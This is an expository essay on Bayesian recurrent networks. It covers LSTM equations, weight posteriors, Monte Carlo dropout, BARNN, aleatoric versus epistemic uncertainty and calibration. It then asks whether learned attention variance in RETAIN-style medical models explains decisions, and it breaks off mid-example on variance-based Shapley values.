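# Bayesian uncertainty as an explanation of how recurrent networks decide

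## Recurrent networks, Bayesian weights and the kinds of uncertainty

A recurrent neural network is a computer program that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each item to the next. Engineers use such networks for tasks such as predicting the next word of a text or estimating how a building will sway in an earthquake. An ordinary recurrent network has a single value for each of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, while a Bayesian one has a probability distribution over its weights, and each of its predictions comes with a measure of uncertainty.

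That measure is useful, for example, for flagging predictions that a person should check. Some researchers have also taken it as evidence about how the network arrives at its output. To judge that idea, we need to know something about what the network computes and what the uncertainty is about.

### The recurrent update

The simplest recurrent network repeats one calculation at every step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, write it, in slightly different notation, as

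$$h_t = \phi(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state, $W$ and $U$ are matrices of weights, $b$ is a vector of constants, and $\phi$ is a fixed function, such as the hyperbolic tangent, that maps each number into a narrow range. The network uses the same weights at every step. An output layer turns the hidden state into a prediction, either once at the end (the score of a film review) or at every step (a probability for each possible next word).

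This rule rewrites the whole state each time, so old information tends to fade. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds gates. A gate is a learned multiplier that controls how much of a value gets through:

$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \operatorname{sigm}(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
f_t &= \operatorname{sigm}(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \\
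o_t &= \operatorname{sigm}(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g) \\
c_t &= f_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ g_t \\
h_t &= o_t \circ \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The function sigm maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\circ$ multiplies two vectors element by element. At each step the network computes a candidate $g_t$ from the new input and the old state. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate enters the cell $c_t$, and the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell stays. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell appears in $h_t$. Both $c_t$ and $h_t$ pass to the next step, so "hidden state" refers to the pair. A forget gate that stays at 0.99 leaves 82% of a stored value after 20 steps, while one that stays at 0.9 leaves 12%.

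The equations are short, but the states they produce are hard to interpret. For example, an LSTM can write molecules in SMILES, a text notation in which two matching digits mark where a ring of atoms opens and closes. Cyclohexane, a ring of six carbon atoms, is written C1CCCCC1. Between the first 1 and the second, the hidden state must hold some trace of the fact that ring 1 is open, but the equations don't determine where in the state that trace is.

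One reason is mixing. Every gate depends, through its matrix $U$, on every element of $h_{t-1}$. The open ring can leave its trace across hundreds of elements, and a single element can serve several purposes at once. Time adds a second kind of mixing. If the cell starts at zero, unrolling its update gives

$$c_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \left(f_t \circ f_{t-1} \circ \cdots \circ f_{k+1}\right) \circ i_k \circ g_k$$

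so the value in a cell is a sum of contributions from every step so far. A value of 0.6 may come from one strong recent entry or from a dozen weak old ones, and the number itself is the same either way.

The network's behavior also doesn't determine which unit does which job. Swapping two units of an LSTM, together with all their weights, leaves the outputs exactly the same. So does flipping the sign of the weights that produce a unit's candidate and of the weights that take in its output. A value of +0.8 in unit 17 therefore has no meaning apart from the rest of the network. An LSTM with two layers of 650 units, a common size in the experiments below, carries 2,600 numbers from one word to the next. People often treat the final hidden state as a summary of the sentence, as Gan, Li and colleagues (2016) note in *Scalable Bayesian Learning of Recurrent Neural Networks for Language Modeling*,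 but no one has specified what its individual values represent.

### A distribution over weights

Ordinary training ends with one set of weights, $\omega$. Bayesian training starts from a prior $p(\omega)$, a distribution over the weights before any data come in. Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior $p(\omega \mid D)$, which gives more probability to weights that fit the training data $D$. To predict an output $y$ for an input $x$, one averages over the posterior:

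$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid D)\, d\omega \;\approx\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y \mid x, \omega_k)$$

Each draw $\omega_k$ defines an ordinary network with fixed weights, called a sampled network. The average of the sampled networks' predictions is the predictive distribution. Gan and colleagues give a typical reason for the extra work, which is that language varies a great deal and a network with a single set of weights may make over-confident predictions on new text.

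Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network with millions of weights, so every method approximates it. Gan and colleagues add random noise to each training update, which keeps the weights moving among values that fit the data well, and save a copy of the weights at intervals. They saved 72 copies for the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text with about 930,000 training words.

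The other main route is variational inference. One picks a simple family of distributions $q(\omega)$ and tunes its parameters until $q$ lies as close as possible to the posterior. Fortunato, Blundell and Vinyals (2017), in *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks*, give each weight its own Gaussian, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and learn both. Training draws weights as $\omega = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, and minimizes

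$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(\omega)}\left[\log p(y_{1:T} \mid x_{1:T}, \omega)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left[q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\right]$$

The first term favors weights that make the training sequences probable. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes moving $q$ away from the prior. Together they determine each $\sigma$. The data reduce it where the exact value of a weight matters, and the prior increases it where the value matters little.

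The formula uses one set of weights for a whole sequence and applies the penalty once per weight, regardless of the sequence's length. Each draw of the weights should therefore stay fixed while the network processes a sequence. In practice, long texts are split into pieces, and Fortunato and colleagues draw new weights for each batch of pieces. The LSTM in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) also keeps each draw fixed, sampling the weights once at the first step, and it averages over 150 draws to make a prediction.

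On the Penn Treebank this network reached a test perplexity of 75.5, against 82.1 for the same LSTM with ordinary dropout. (A perplexity of 80 is equivalent to guessing among 80 equally likely words, so lower is better.) Fortunato and colleagues used only the means $\mu$ to get 75.5, because averaging over draws did not improve the result significantly. The distribution seems to have helped mainly by regularizing training. It is also crude. Its Gaussians are independent, so $q$ cannot represent trade-offs between weights, and Fortunato and colleagues warn that variational methods typically underestimate the uncertainty in the posterior.

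### Dropout as a posterior

Dropout is an older method of reducing overfitting that switches off a random selection of units during training. In recurrent networks, researchers used to draw a new selection, or mask, at every time step. They did not apply dropout to the connections between successive hidden states, because they believed the noise would build up over a long sequence and obscure the signal.

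Gal and Ghahramani reached a different rule by reading dropout as variational inference. Their $q$ treats each row of a weight matrix as a mixture of two narrow Gaussians, one centered on zero and one on a learned vector $m$:

$$q(w) = p\,\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I) + (1-p)\,\mathcal{N}(m, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $p$ is the dropout rate, which the experimenter chooses. A draw from the first Gaussian amounts to switching a unit off. Because the whole sequence must use a single draw of the weights, the same dropout mask applies at every step, including to the recurrent connections. When the mask applies to words, it removes word types, so in "the dog and the cat" it removes both instances of "the" or neither.

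To predict, Gal and Ghahramani keep dropout on and average the predictions over masks, a procedure called Monte Carlo dropout. Averaging over 1,000 masks lowered their large LSTM's perplexity on the Penn Treebank from 75.2 to 73.4. They measured accuracy and left the assessment of model uncertainty to future work. Others have since done so with the same method. For example, Sapkota, Li and Li (2026), in *Variational LSTM with Augmented Inputs*, apply it to an LSTM that predicts how structures respond to earthquakes and wind, and use the spread of predictions across masks as the confidence bound.

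How much can such a variance reveal about a particular weight? The mixture gives a direct answer. The variance of a weight with learned value $m$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}(w) = \sigma^2 + p(1-p)\,m^2$$

and $\sigma^2$ is tiny. At a dropout rate of 0.5, every weight has a standard deviation of about half the size of $m$. A large variance means a large weight and nothing more.

Melis, Blundell and colleagues (2018), in *Pushing the bounds of dropout*, repeat a related complaint from Osband (2016). Because the dropout rate and the small variances are constants, this posterior does not concentrate as data accumulate, which is odd for a Bayesian model. They add that the theory works almost as well with a new mask at every step, and that this version performs about equally well in LSTMs. They think dropout primarily trains a single deterministic network, with a continuum of noisy versions around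 it. In their tests, the fit to the training data improved steadily as they reduced the noise at evaluation. If they are right, disagreement across masks measures how well the network withstands damage, rather than uncertainty about which model is correct.

### Weights that change at every step

Coscia, Welling and colleagues (2025), in *BARNN*, drop the rule that a draw must last for a whole sequence. (The name stands for Bayesian autoregressive and recurrent neural network. The survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026) lists it among current Bayesian recurrent forecasters.) In BARNN the weights of layer $l$ at step $t$ are

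$$\omega_t^l = \alpha_t^l\, \Omega^l\, (1 + \epsilon), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

The matrix $\Omega^l$ holds ordinary, fixed weights. A small additional network, an encoder, computes the positive number $\alpha_t^l$ from the latest input and the previous hidden state. The prior comes from the values of $\alpha$ typical at that step across the training sequences, and the training penalty discourages values far from those.

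Under this formula, the distribution over weights now depends on the input sequence as well as the training data, and a sampled network, in the strict sense of one set of weights, lasts for a single step. Because $\alpha$ scales the average weight along with the noise, it acts rather like an extra gate on an entire layer.

The change improved the results in the molecule task. Coscia and colleagues trained LSTMs on about 1.9 million SMILES strings and inspected 50,000 generated ones. Most of the invalid strings had ring errors, typically a ring that opened and never closed. BARNN made about 30% fewer of these errors than an LSTM with ordinary dropout and about 50% fewer than a plain LSTM. The overall share of valid strings improved less, to 95.1% for BARNN from 94.6% for the LSTM with dropout and 93.0% for the plain LSTM. So BARNN is better at keeping track of open rings, though the experiment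 does not show which units do this.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

An average over sampled networks combines two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is due to randomness in the data and would remain even if one knew the right model. Epistemic uncertainty is due to limited knowledge of the right model, and more data can reduce it. In the work of Sapkota and colleagues, aleatoric uncertainty comes from differences in shaking between earthquake records and from variation in the structure's properties. There is also epistemic uncertainty because the LSTM was trained on a limited number of simulations.

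For numerical predictions, the law of total variance separates the two. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, write the split as

$$\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{\omega}\left(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, \omega]\right)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x, \omega)\right]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

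Suppose three sampled networks forecast a sway of 10, 12 and 14 centimeters, each with a variance of 1. The variance of the three forecasts is about 2.7 and the average of the three variances is 1, so the total is about 3.7. Coscia and colleagues calculate this sum at every step of a recurrent network.

Separating epistemic uncertainty from the total can show gaps in the data that the total does not. Depeweg and colleagues sampled 750 points, most of them in three clusters, from a curve with noise that varied along its length. Epistemic uncertainty was high in the gaps between clusters, where new data would help most, but total uncertainty did not distinguish those gaps.

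When the output is a category, entropy takes the place of variance. The entropy of a set of probabilities is $H = -\sum p \log_2 p$, and a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The split becomes

$$H\left[\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\, p(y \mid x, \omega)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\, H\left[p(y \mid x, \omega)\right] + I(y; \omega \mid x)$$

The left side is the entropy of the predictive distribution. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. The last term is the epistemic part, the mutual information between the output and the weights. It measures how much one would learn about the output, on average, by finding out which sampled network is right.

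Say the question is whether the next character in a SMILES string closes a ring. Here are two sets of sampled networks with the same average answer:

| | Every network outputs 0.5 | Half output 0.99, half 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the average | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of one network | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.92 bits |
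| Aleatoric variance | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Epistemic variance | 0 | 0.24 |

The averages alone do not distinguish the two cases. In the first, every network assigns equal probability to both outcomes. In the second, the predictions of half the networks directly contradict those of the other half, and more training data should show which half is wrong.

In the right-hand column, each network computes its answer with 99% confidence, and its hidden state need not encode the fact that half the others give a different answer. This matters a good deal for questions about mechanism, because the 0.92 bits are a property of the whole collection and arise only when somebody runs all the networks and compares the results.

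The line between the two kinds also moves with the model. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modeling convention: the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the chosen type of model and its inputs. A model that sees only the last character of a SMILES string has to treat the closing of a ring as chance. An LSTM that carries the open ring forward does not. (The entropy version has a technical weakness as well, since mutual information can stay low when networks give diffuse but different probabilities.)

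### Calibration

Whether any of these numbers can be trusted depends partly on calibration, which is how closely the confidence a model assigns to its answers matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated model gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them.

Coscia and colleagues measure the calibration of numerical forecasts with the expected calibration error. For every level $p$ between 0 and 1, they take the value below which the outcome should fall with probability $p$, count how often it really does, and average the gap:

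$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim U(0,1)}\left[\,|p - p_{\text{obs}}|\,\right]$$

On the Burgers equation, a standard test from fluid dynamics, BARNN had an error of 0.05, against 0.17 for Monte Carlo dropout. On two other equations its errors were 0.04 and 0.10, but there it beat the next-best method, which simply perturbs the starting conditions, by only 0.01, well within the variation between training runs. These tests used equation solvers that predict each state from the one before, and they don't show how well calibrated the LSTM that generates molecules is.

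Fortunato and colleagues ran a looser test. They gave their network the Penn Treebank test text backwards, reasoning that a good model should be less certain about reversed English, and measured how much the entropy per word rose. It rose by about 0.67 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) for their network and under 0.58 for Monte Carlo dropout. They describe the larger rise as better calibration, although the test doesn't compare confidence with how often the predictions are right. Most of the rise was present in the output of a single network, without sampling. Entropy rose by almost 0.65 nats when their network used only its mean weights, and the dropout network's entropy rose more with dropout off, by just under 0.62.

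Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, even though the forecast is the same for rainy days and dry ones.

### Where a variance can sit

Models attach variances to different things, and the word "uncertainty" covers them all. It helps to ask what would make each variance shrink.

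| Where the variance sits | What it describes | What would shrink it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | How far the training data pin down the model | More training data, if the approximation allows it |
| Internal signals | Random variation in inputs, gates or hidden states while the network runs | Less noise, by design or through training |
| Output | The scatter of outcomes for a given input | More informative inputs |
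| The network's own estimate of the world | How well the inputs so far pin down something the network cannot observe | A new observation |

How much a weight's variance tells us depends on the method. Fortunato and colleagues ranked the weights of their trained network by $|\mu|/\sigma$, the size of the mean relative to the standard deviation, and could set about 80% of them to zero with little effect on perplexity, so the individual $\sigma$ is informative there. In BARNN this ratio equals 1 for every weight by construction, and under dropout it depends only on the dropout rate, so neither method offers such a ranking. The width of the weight posterior also doesn't have to track the uncertainty of the output. In graph networks, which process data made of nodes and links, *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the weight posterior widened with more data while predictive uncertainty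 fell.

Internal signals are a broad class that includes, for example, the extra random input Depeweg and colleagues feed their network to represent unmeasured factors. They count its effect as aleatoric. Internal signals can be hard to distinguish from weight variance, since switching off a unit is the same operation as zeroing a row of weights.

A network usually computes its output variance separately for each input, though the variance can also be a constant. In BARNN's equation solvers, the output variance is not learned, so all the learned randomness is in the weights.

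The last row of the table differs in kind from the others. If a recurrent network is steering a robot and the camera fails for ten seconds, a well-trained network might carry forward a best guess of the robot's position, along with a quantity that grows as the guess gets more out of date. A designer doesn't need to have built in that quantity, and the weights can be ordinary fixed numbers. To find out whether a network tracks its uncertainty this way, researchers have to search its hidden state.

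Different evidence reduces the uncertainty in the weight posterior and in this internal estimate. Another million training runs would narrow the posterior over the weights, but the robot in the dark would still lack information about where it is. Switching its camera back on would let it determine its position without narrowing the posterior. The first kind of uncertainty concerns what the analyst knows about the model, and the last concerns the information the model has about its environment. Confusing the two can make the analyst's uncertainty look like hesitation by the network.

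### What counts as a mechanism

A mechanism here is the causal process inside the network that turns inputs into outputs, including which units carry which information. For the molecule-writing LSTM, one mechanistic explanation might be that a certain group of units stores the digit of the open ring and a forget gate clears those units once the ring closes.

Forecasting the network's performance does not explain how it decides. Coscia and colleagues found no ring errors in strings with up to four rings, and more errors as the number of rings rose above four. Anyone can use that pattern to predict which molecules will come out wrong without knowing how the network works.

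An explanation of the mechanism must predict the network's behavior in cases that were not used to develop the explanation. For example, if the units can store only one digit, the network should fail on strings in which two rings are open at once. The explanation must also predict the results of an intervention, a deliberate change to an internal value. Setting the units to zero halfway through C1CCCCC1 should remove the closing 1 but leave the rest of the string grammatical. Copying in the values from a string where ring 2 is open should make the network write a 2.

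## The case that variance shows which inputs a decision rests on

An attribution is a score for how much an input contributed to an output. A network that predicts whether a patient in intensive care will die might give blood pressure and heart rate the same score, 0.4. If the scores contain random noise, we can run the network 100 times and look at the spread. The score for blood pressure might stay between 0.35 and 0.45 while the score for heart rate varies between −0.3 and 1.1. A doctor has good reason to treat the two scores differently, just as a statistician would treat two equal regression coefficients differently if one had a much larger standard error.

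The argument is stronger when the noise is part of the calculation that produces the prediction. The mutual information in the previous section arises only when somebody compares many networks. But if a single network uses noisy importance scores to compute its prediction, the amount of noise changes the output, and a researcher can reasonably call the variance a working part of the network. Heo, Lee and colleagues built such a network for hospital records in *Uncertainty-Aware Attention for Reliable Interpretation and Prediction* (2018).

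### How RETAIN weighs a medical history

They started from a recurrent network that Choi, Bahadori and colleagues introduced in *RETAIN* (2016). It uses attention, which means that for each input the network computes weights that set how much each part of the input counts in a sum. In most attention networks of the time, a recurrent network read the sequence first, and the attention weights then combined its hidden states. A hidden state mixes information from many steps, so a large weight on step 12 doesn't mean that the entries at step 12 matter. Choi and colleagues instead kept the vectors in the sum simple and used recurrent networks only to compute the weights.

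Suppose the vector $x_j$ lists the diagnoses, drugs and procedures from a patient's visit $j$. A matrix $E$ turns the list into a shorter vector, $v_j = E x_j$. Two recurrent networks read these vectors backward, from the latest visit to the first, with hidden states $g_j$ and $h_j$. For a yes-or-no prediction, the rest of the calculation is

$$
\begin{aligned}
e_j &= w_\alpha^\top g_j + b_\alpha, & \alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n &= \operatorname{softmax}(e_1,\dots,e_n) \\
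d_j &= W_\beta h_j + b_\beta, & \beta_j &= \tanh(d_j) \\
c &= \sum_j \alpha_j\, \beta_j \circ v_j, & \hat y &= \operatorname{sigm}(w^\top c + b)
\end{aligned}
$$

Softmax turns the scores $e_j$ into positive weights that add up to 1, so $\alpha_j$ is visit $j$'s share of the weight. Each value in the vector $\beta_j$ lies between −1 and 1, and can shrink the matching element of $v_j$ or flip its sign. The predicted probability is $\hat y$.

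Because $v_j$ is only a weighted sum of the entries in the record, the log-odds of the prediction split exactly into one term per entry:

$$\log\frac{\hat y}{1-\hat y} = b + \sum_j \sum_k \kappa_{jk}, \qquad \kappa_{jk} = \alpha_j\, w^\top(\beta_j \circ E_k)\, x_{jk}$$

Here $E_k$ is the column of $E$ for entry $k$, and $\kappa_{jk}$ is that entry's contribution at visit $j$. A diagnosis with a contribution of 0.7 doubles the odds. On the records of 263,683 patients, RETAIN predicted heart failure about as accurately as an ordinary recurrent network, which doesn't show how much each entry contributed.

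However, this breakdown is incomplete, because Choi and colleagues derive it with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ held fixed. Those weights also depend on the record, and all of RETAIN's recurrent processing goes into computing them. If we delete a diagnosis from visit 12, the recurrent networks compute a new $\beta$ for visit 12 and all earlier visits, and the softmax can change the $\alpha$ of every visit. A diagnosis may therefore matter mostly because it changes the weights on other visits, an effect that its own contribution leaves out.

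### Adding a learned variance

Heo and colleagues made the scores $e_j$ and $d_j$ random. If $z$ stands for any of these scores and $a$ for the attention weight that comes from it, then

$$z \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\mu(x,\omega),\ \sigma^2(x,\omega)\right), \qquad a = \pi(z)$$

where $\pi$ is softmax or tanh. The hidden states $g_j$ and $h_j$ feed two sets of output weights, one for the mean and one for the logarithm of the variance, so each patient and each visit gets its own noise level. An earlier kind of random attention switched each input on with some probability $p$, which fixes the variance at $p(1-p)$. With a Gaussian, a strong attention weight can be either steady or noisy. The symbol $\omega$ stands for the weights of the two recurrent networks, and Heo and colleagues apply Monte Carlo dropout to these, so the model also has some epistemic uncertainty.

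A noisy score counts for less, as Heo and colleagues intended. If one element of $d_j$ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the corresponding element of $\beta_j$ averages 0.76. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the average falls to about 0.43, because tanh levels off at 1 and low draws pull the average down more than high draws raise it.

The noise is in the weights for a visit, not in the individual entries in the record, and the formula for $\kappa_{jk}$ multiplies those weights by the value $x_{jk}$. With the same attention, tripling a value triples both its contribution and the spread of that contribution, and a value of zero has no spread. Dropout has a similar flaw, since a large variance there just means a large weight.

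### What the training objective rewards

Does this variance measure how certain the network is about an input? That depends on how training sets it. Heo and colleagues begin with the standard objective of variational inference, a lower bound on the log-probability of the training labels:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\log p(Y \mid X) \ \ge\ & \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(Y \mid X, Z, \omega)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left[q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\right] \\
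& - \mathrm{KL}\left[q(Z \mid X, Y, \omega)\,\|\,p(Z \mid X, \omega)\right]
\end{aligned}
$$

The first two terms work as they do in Fortunato and colleagues' objective, and with dropout the second becomes an ordinary penalty on large weights. The third term concerns the attention scores $Z$. The distribution $q(Z \mid X, Y, \omega)$ should approximate the posterior over the scores, which is what one would believe about them after seeing the patient's outcome. The conditional prior, $p(Z \mid X, \omega)$, is computed by the network from the record alone.

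Nobody knows the outcome when a new patient comes in, so Heo and colleagues drop $Y$ from $q$ and set $q$ equal to the conditional prior. This is a common choice, and they note that it works well in practice. But the divergence between a distribution and itself is zero, so the third term vanishes and leaves

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_n \log p\left(y^{(n)} \mid \tilde z^{(n)}, x^{(n)}\right) - \lambda \lVert M \rVert^2$$

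where $\tilde z$ is a random draw of the scores and $M$ holds the weights under dropout. Nothing in this objective compares $\sigma$ with the width of a posterior. The attention scores have no counterpart to the divergence term that widens the distributions of unimportant weights in a Bayesian LSTM.

What keeps the noise from disappearing, then? For a yes-or-no outcome, the log-probability of the right answer is a concave function of the log-odds. Noise that leaves the average log-odds unchanged therefore always lowers the first term, by approximately

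$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat y(1-\hat y)\,\operatorname{Var}(\text{log-odds})$$

The weight penalty instead pulls the weights that determine the log-variance toward zero. If they reached zero, every patient would have the same noise level. The learned variance is a compromise between the two effects, and is best described as noise that training did not remove.

If a contribution has a small variance, noise there would probably have made the network's predictions worse. A large variance is harder to interpret, because the input may be unreliable, it may have little bearing on the outcome, or the prediction may be so extreme that noise barely affects it. By the formula above, the same noise worsens the prediction about 25 times as much at a predicted risk of 50% as at 1%.

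### Results on hospital records

Heo and colleagues tested six prediction tasks on three sets of records. The best documented set, PhysioNet, has 36 signals, such as temperature and heart rate, recorded over 48 hours for 4,000 intensive-care patients. The table gives the results for predicting death. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, and calibration error is in percentage points.

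| | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| RETAIN | 0.765 | 7.23 |
| With the same noise level for every patient | 0.776 | 5.03 |
| With a noise level that depends on the patient | 0.783 | 4.22 |

The middle row matters most here. Its version uses the same noise level for everyone, which can't show which inputs are reliable for a particular patient, yet it achieved almost two thirds of the gain in AUROC and nearly three quarters of the gain in calibration. The differences in AUROC are also small compared with the margins of error (0.01 to 0.02). Still, the patient-specific version was better calibrated than the middle one on all six tasks, so letting the noise level vary by patient seems to help.

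The spread of the predictions also helps decide when a model should abstain, and a hospital could use it this way without knowing anything about individual inputs. Heo and colleagues ran each case through the models 30 times and let them decline to answer if the results varied too much. In the sepsis task, at the setting where 70% of all cases got a correct answer, their best version was wrong on 0.17% of cases and RETAIN with dropout was wrong on 2.51%.

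Heo and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence about the inputs themselves. One is a single patient, whose case they examined with a physician's help. Staff had just put the patient on mechanical ventilation, and the patient's score on the Glasgow coma scale, a measure of consciousness, had dropped from 15 to 10. The model gave weight to both facts with very low variance. It also gave weight to a heart rate of 57, slightly below the normal range, and to urine output, but with high variance. Heo and colleagues suspect an artifact in the urine output because the earlier readings were missing. Plain RETAIN gave weight to two blood pressure readings within the normal range.

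They also compared the models with clinicians, who marked the variables they considered meaningful in the records of men and women from ten age groups, about 132 per record. RETAIN picked out 75% of the variables the clinicians marked, and the new model picked out 87%. Of the variables the clinicians left unmarked, RETAIN passed over 68% and the new model 82%. These gains are substantial, but they concern which variables got attention, and nobody asked the clinicians which contributions should be uncertain.

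The third test depends less on human judgment. Heo and colleagues added random noise to the data, so they knew which features were bad. Using a cutoff of 0.01 on the attention weights, they report that their model detected 86% of the noisy features and RETAIN detected 59%. This is good evidence that the model handles corrupted inputs differently, though here too they measured attention weights and not variances.

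### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people who know the subject, and faithful if it correctly identifies what the model's output depends on. Agreement with clinicians is evidence of plausibility. If a network predicted death partly from how often nurses take measurements, for instance, an explanation that highlighted only the coma score would convince clinicians without being faithful.

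Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) found in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* that one of the two properties can be present without the other. They trained non-recurrent image classifiers to identify three types of brain tumor from scans. One version was also trained to keep its heat maps consistent when the image was flipped or cropped. With this extra training, the hottest pixel fell inside the tumor in 36% of scans, up from 27%, and the share of the heat inside the tumor rose from 11% to 18%.

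Akter and colleagues also removed and restored pixels in order of their heat to test whether the hot pixels affected the output. One score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, another worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better), and a third stayed at 0.57. They add that earlier work on the same scans had predicted the type of tumor from parts of the image outside the tumor. If a classifier does that, a heat map that agrees perfectly with the radiologists misrepresents what the classifier relies on.

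### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers have argued since at least 2019 about whether attention weights faithfully explain predictions, mostly without reference to variance. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested attention on top of bidirectional LSTMs. They reasoned that if attention identifies the words behind a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights substantially should change the prediction.

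Neither held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a measure of how sensitive the output is to each word was about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. There were also often completely different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the network's output was 0.01 with both. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. When a patient did have the disease, the prediction usually depended on a few telltale words, and changing the weights changed it.

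Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had treated the attention weights as separate from the network that computes them. An average review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so some other set of weights will nearly always produce the same number, but the network could not necessarily have learned to produce those weights. They also argued that attention offers one explanation among several, so the existence of another does not refute it.

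Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible. This was harder than changing the weights one review at a time, but it worked with almost no loss of accuracy. However, when they used the alternative weights to guide a simpler model that looks at words one by one, it scored 0.70 on film reviews, against 0.91 with the original weights and 0.86 with equal weights on every word. So the original weights contain information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter still concede that anyone who wants the one faithful account of a prediction should be wary of attention.

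In a third response, *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why researchers who want to score the inputs faithfully don't use methods designed for that purpose. The dispute has never been formally settled, and *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) still describes it as a debate. Many researchers now treat attention as a hypothesis and test it by removing parts of the input. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) calls attention partial transparency and checks it by deleting the sentences with the highest weights. In *CVTA*, Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) likewise use erasure tests to check the attention weights of their forecasting model, which is designed for settings such as intensive care. For transformers, the networks behind today's language models, *Interpreting Transformers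 Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) considers raw attention weights insufficient evidence of causal importance and describes a shift toward intervening on the components that compute them.

Jain and Wallace attribute the weak correlation to the recurrent encoder, whose hidden states mix information from all the words. When they replaced it with a simple layer that handles each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. RETAIN's visit vectors don't mix information across visits either, which counts in its favor. But Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they measured sensitivity, as Choi and colleagues do in their formula, so this result doesn't address how an entry can change the weights on other visits.

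A learned variance can show that other attention weights would do just as well only if those weights are close to the ones the model uses. The noise in Heo and colleagues' model is independent for each score and spreads around a single solution, while the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found involve coordinated changes to many weights at once. Every variance could therefore be small, and a very different set of weights could still give the same answer.

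A straightforward way to test the variance would be to find pairs of inputs with the same average contribution but different variances, delete each input in turn, and see whether deleting the lower-variance one affects the decision more. Heo and colleagues report no such test.

### Dividing the variance among the inputs

Another approach is to take the variance of the prediction and ask how much of it each input accounts for. Liu and Srivastava (2024), in *Explain Variance of Prediction in Variational Time Series Models*, do this for variational recurrent networks. At each step, such a network computes a mean $\mu_t$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t$ from the latest input and the previous hidden state. It draws a random vector $z_t$ from that distribution, makes its prediction from $z_t$, and feeds $z_t$ into the next hidden state. If the log-odds are a weighted sum of the elements of $z_t$,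 their variance is simply

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{log-odds}) = \sum_i w_i^2\, \sigma_i^2$$

For a more complicated output function $f$, Liu and Srivastava use the approximation $\operatorname{Var}[f(z)] \approx \sigma^2 f'(\mu)^2$. In both cases the variance is an ordinary function of the inputs and can be computed without sampling.

They divide it up with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. The inputs are the players. If $v(S)$ is the payoff when only the inputs in the set $S$ are present, and there are $m$ inputs in total, the share of input $j$ is

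$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, j} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\left[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\right]$$

The Shapley value of input $j$ is the average change in the payoff when $j$ is added, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added. The usual version, SHAP, uses the prediction as the payoff. Liu and Srivastava use the variance instead and call the result variance SHAP.

Suppose a prediction has a variance of 0.10 with neither of two inputs, 0.06 with A alone, 0.08 with B alone and 0.02 with both. There are two possible orders:

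| Order of arrival | Change when A joins | Change when B joins |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| B, then A | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Average | −0.05 | −0.03 |

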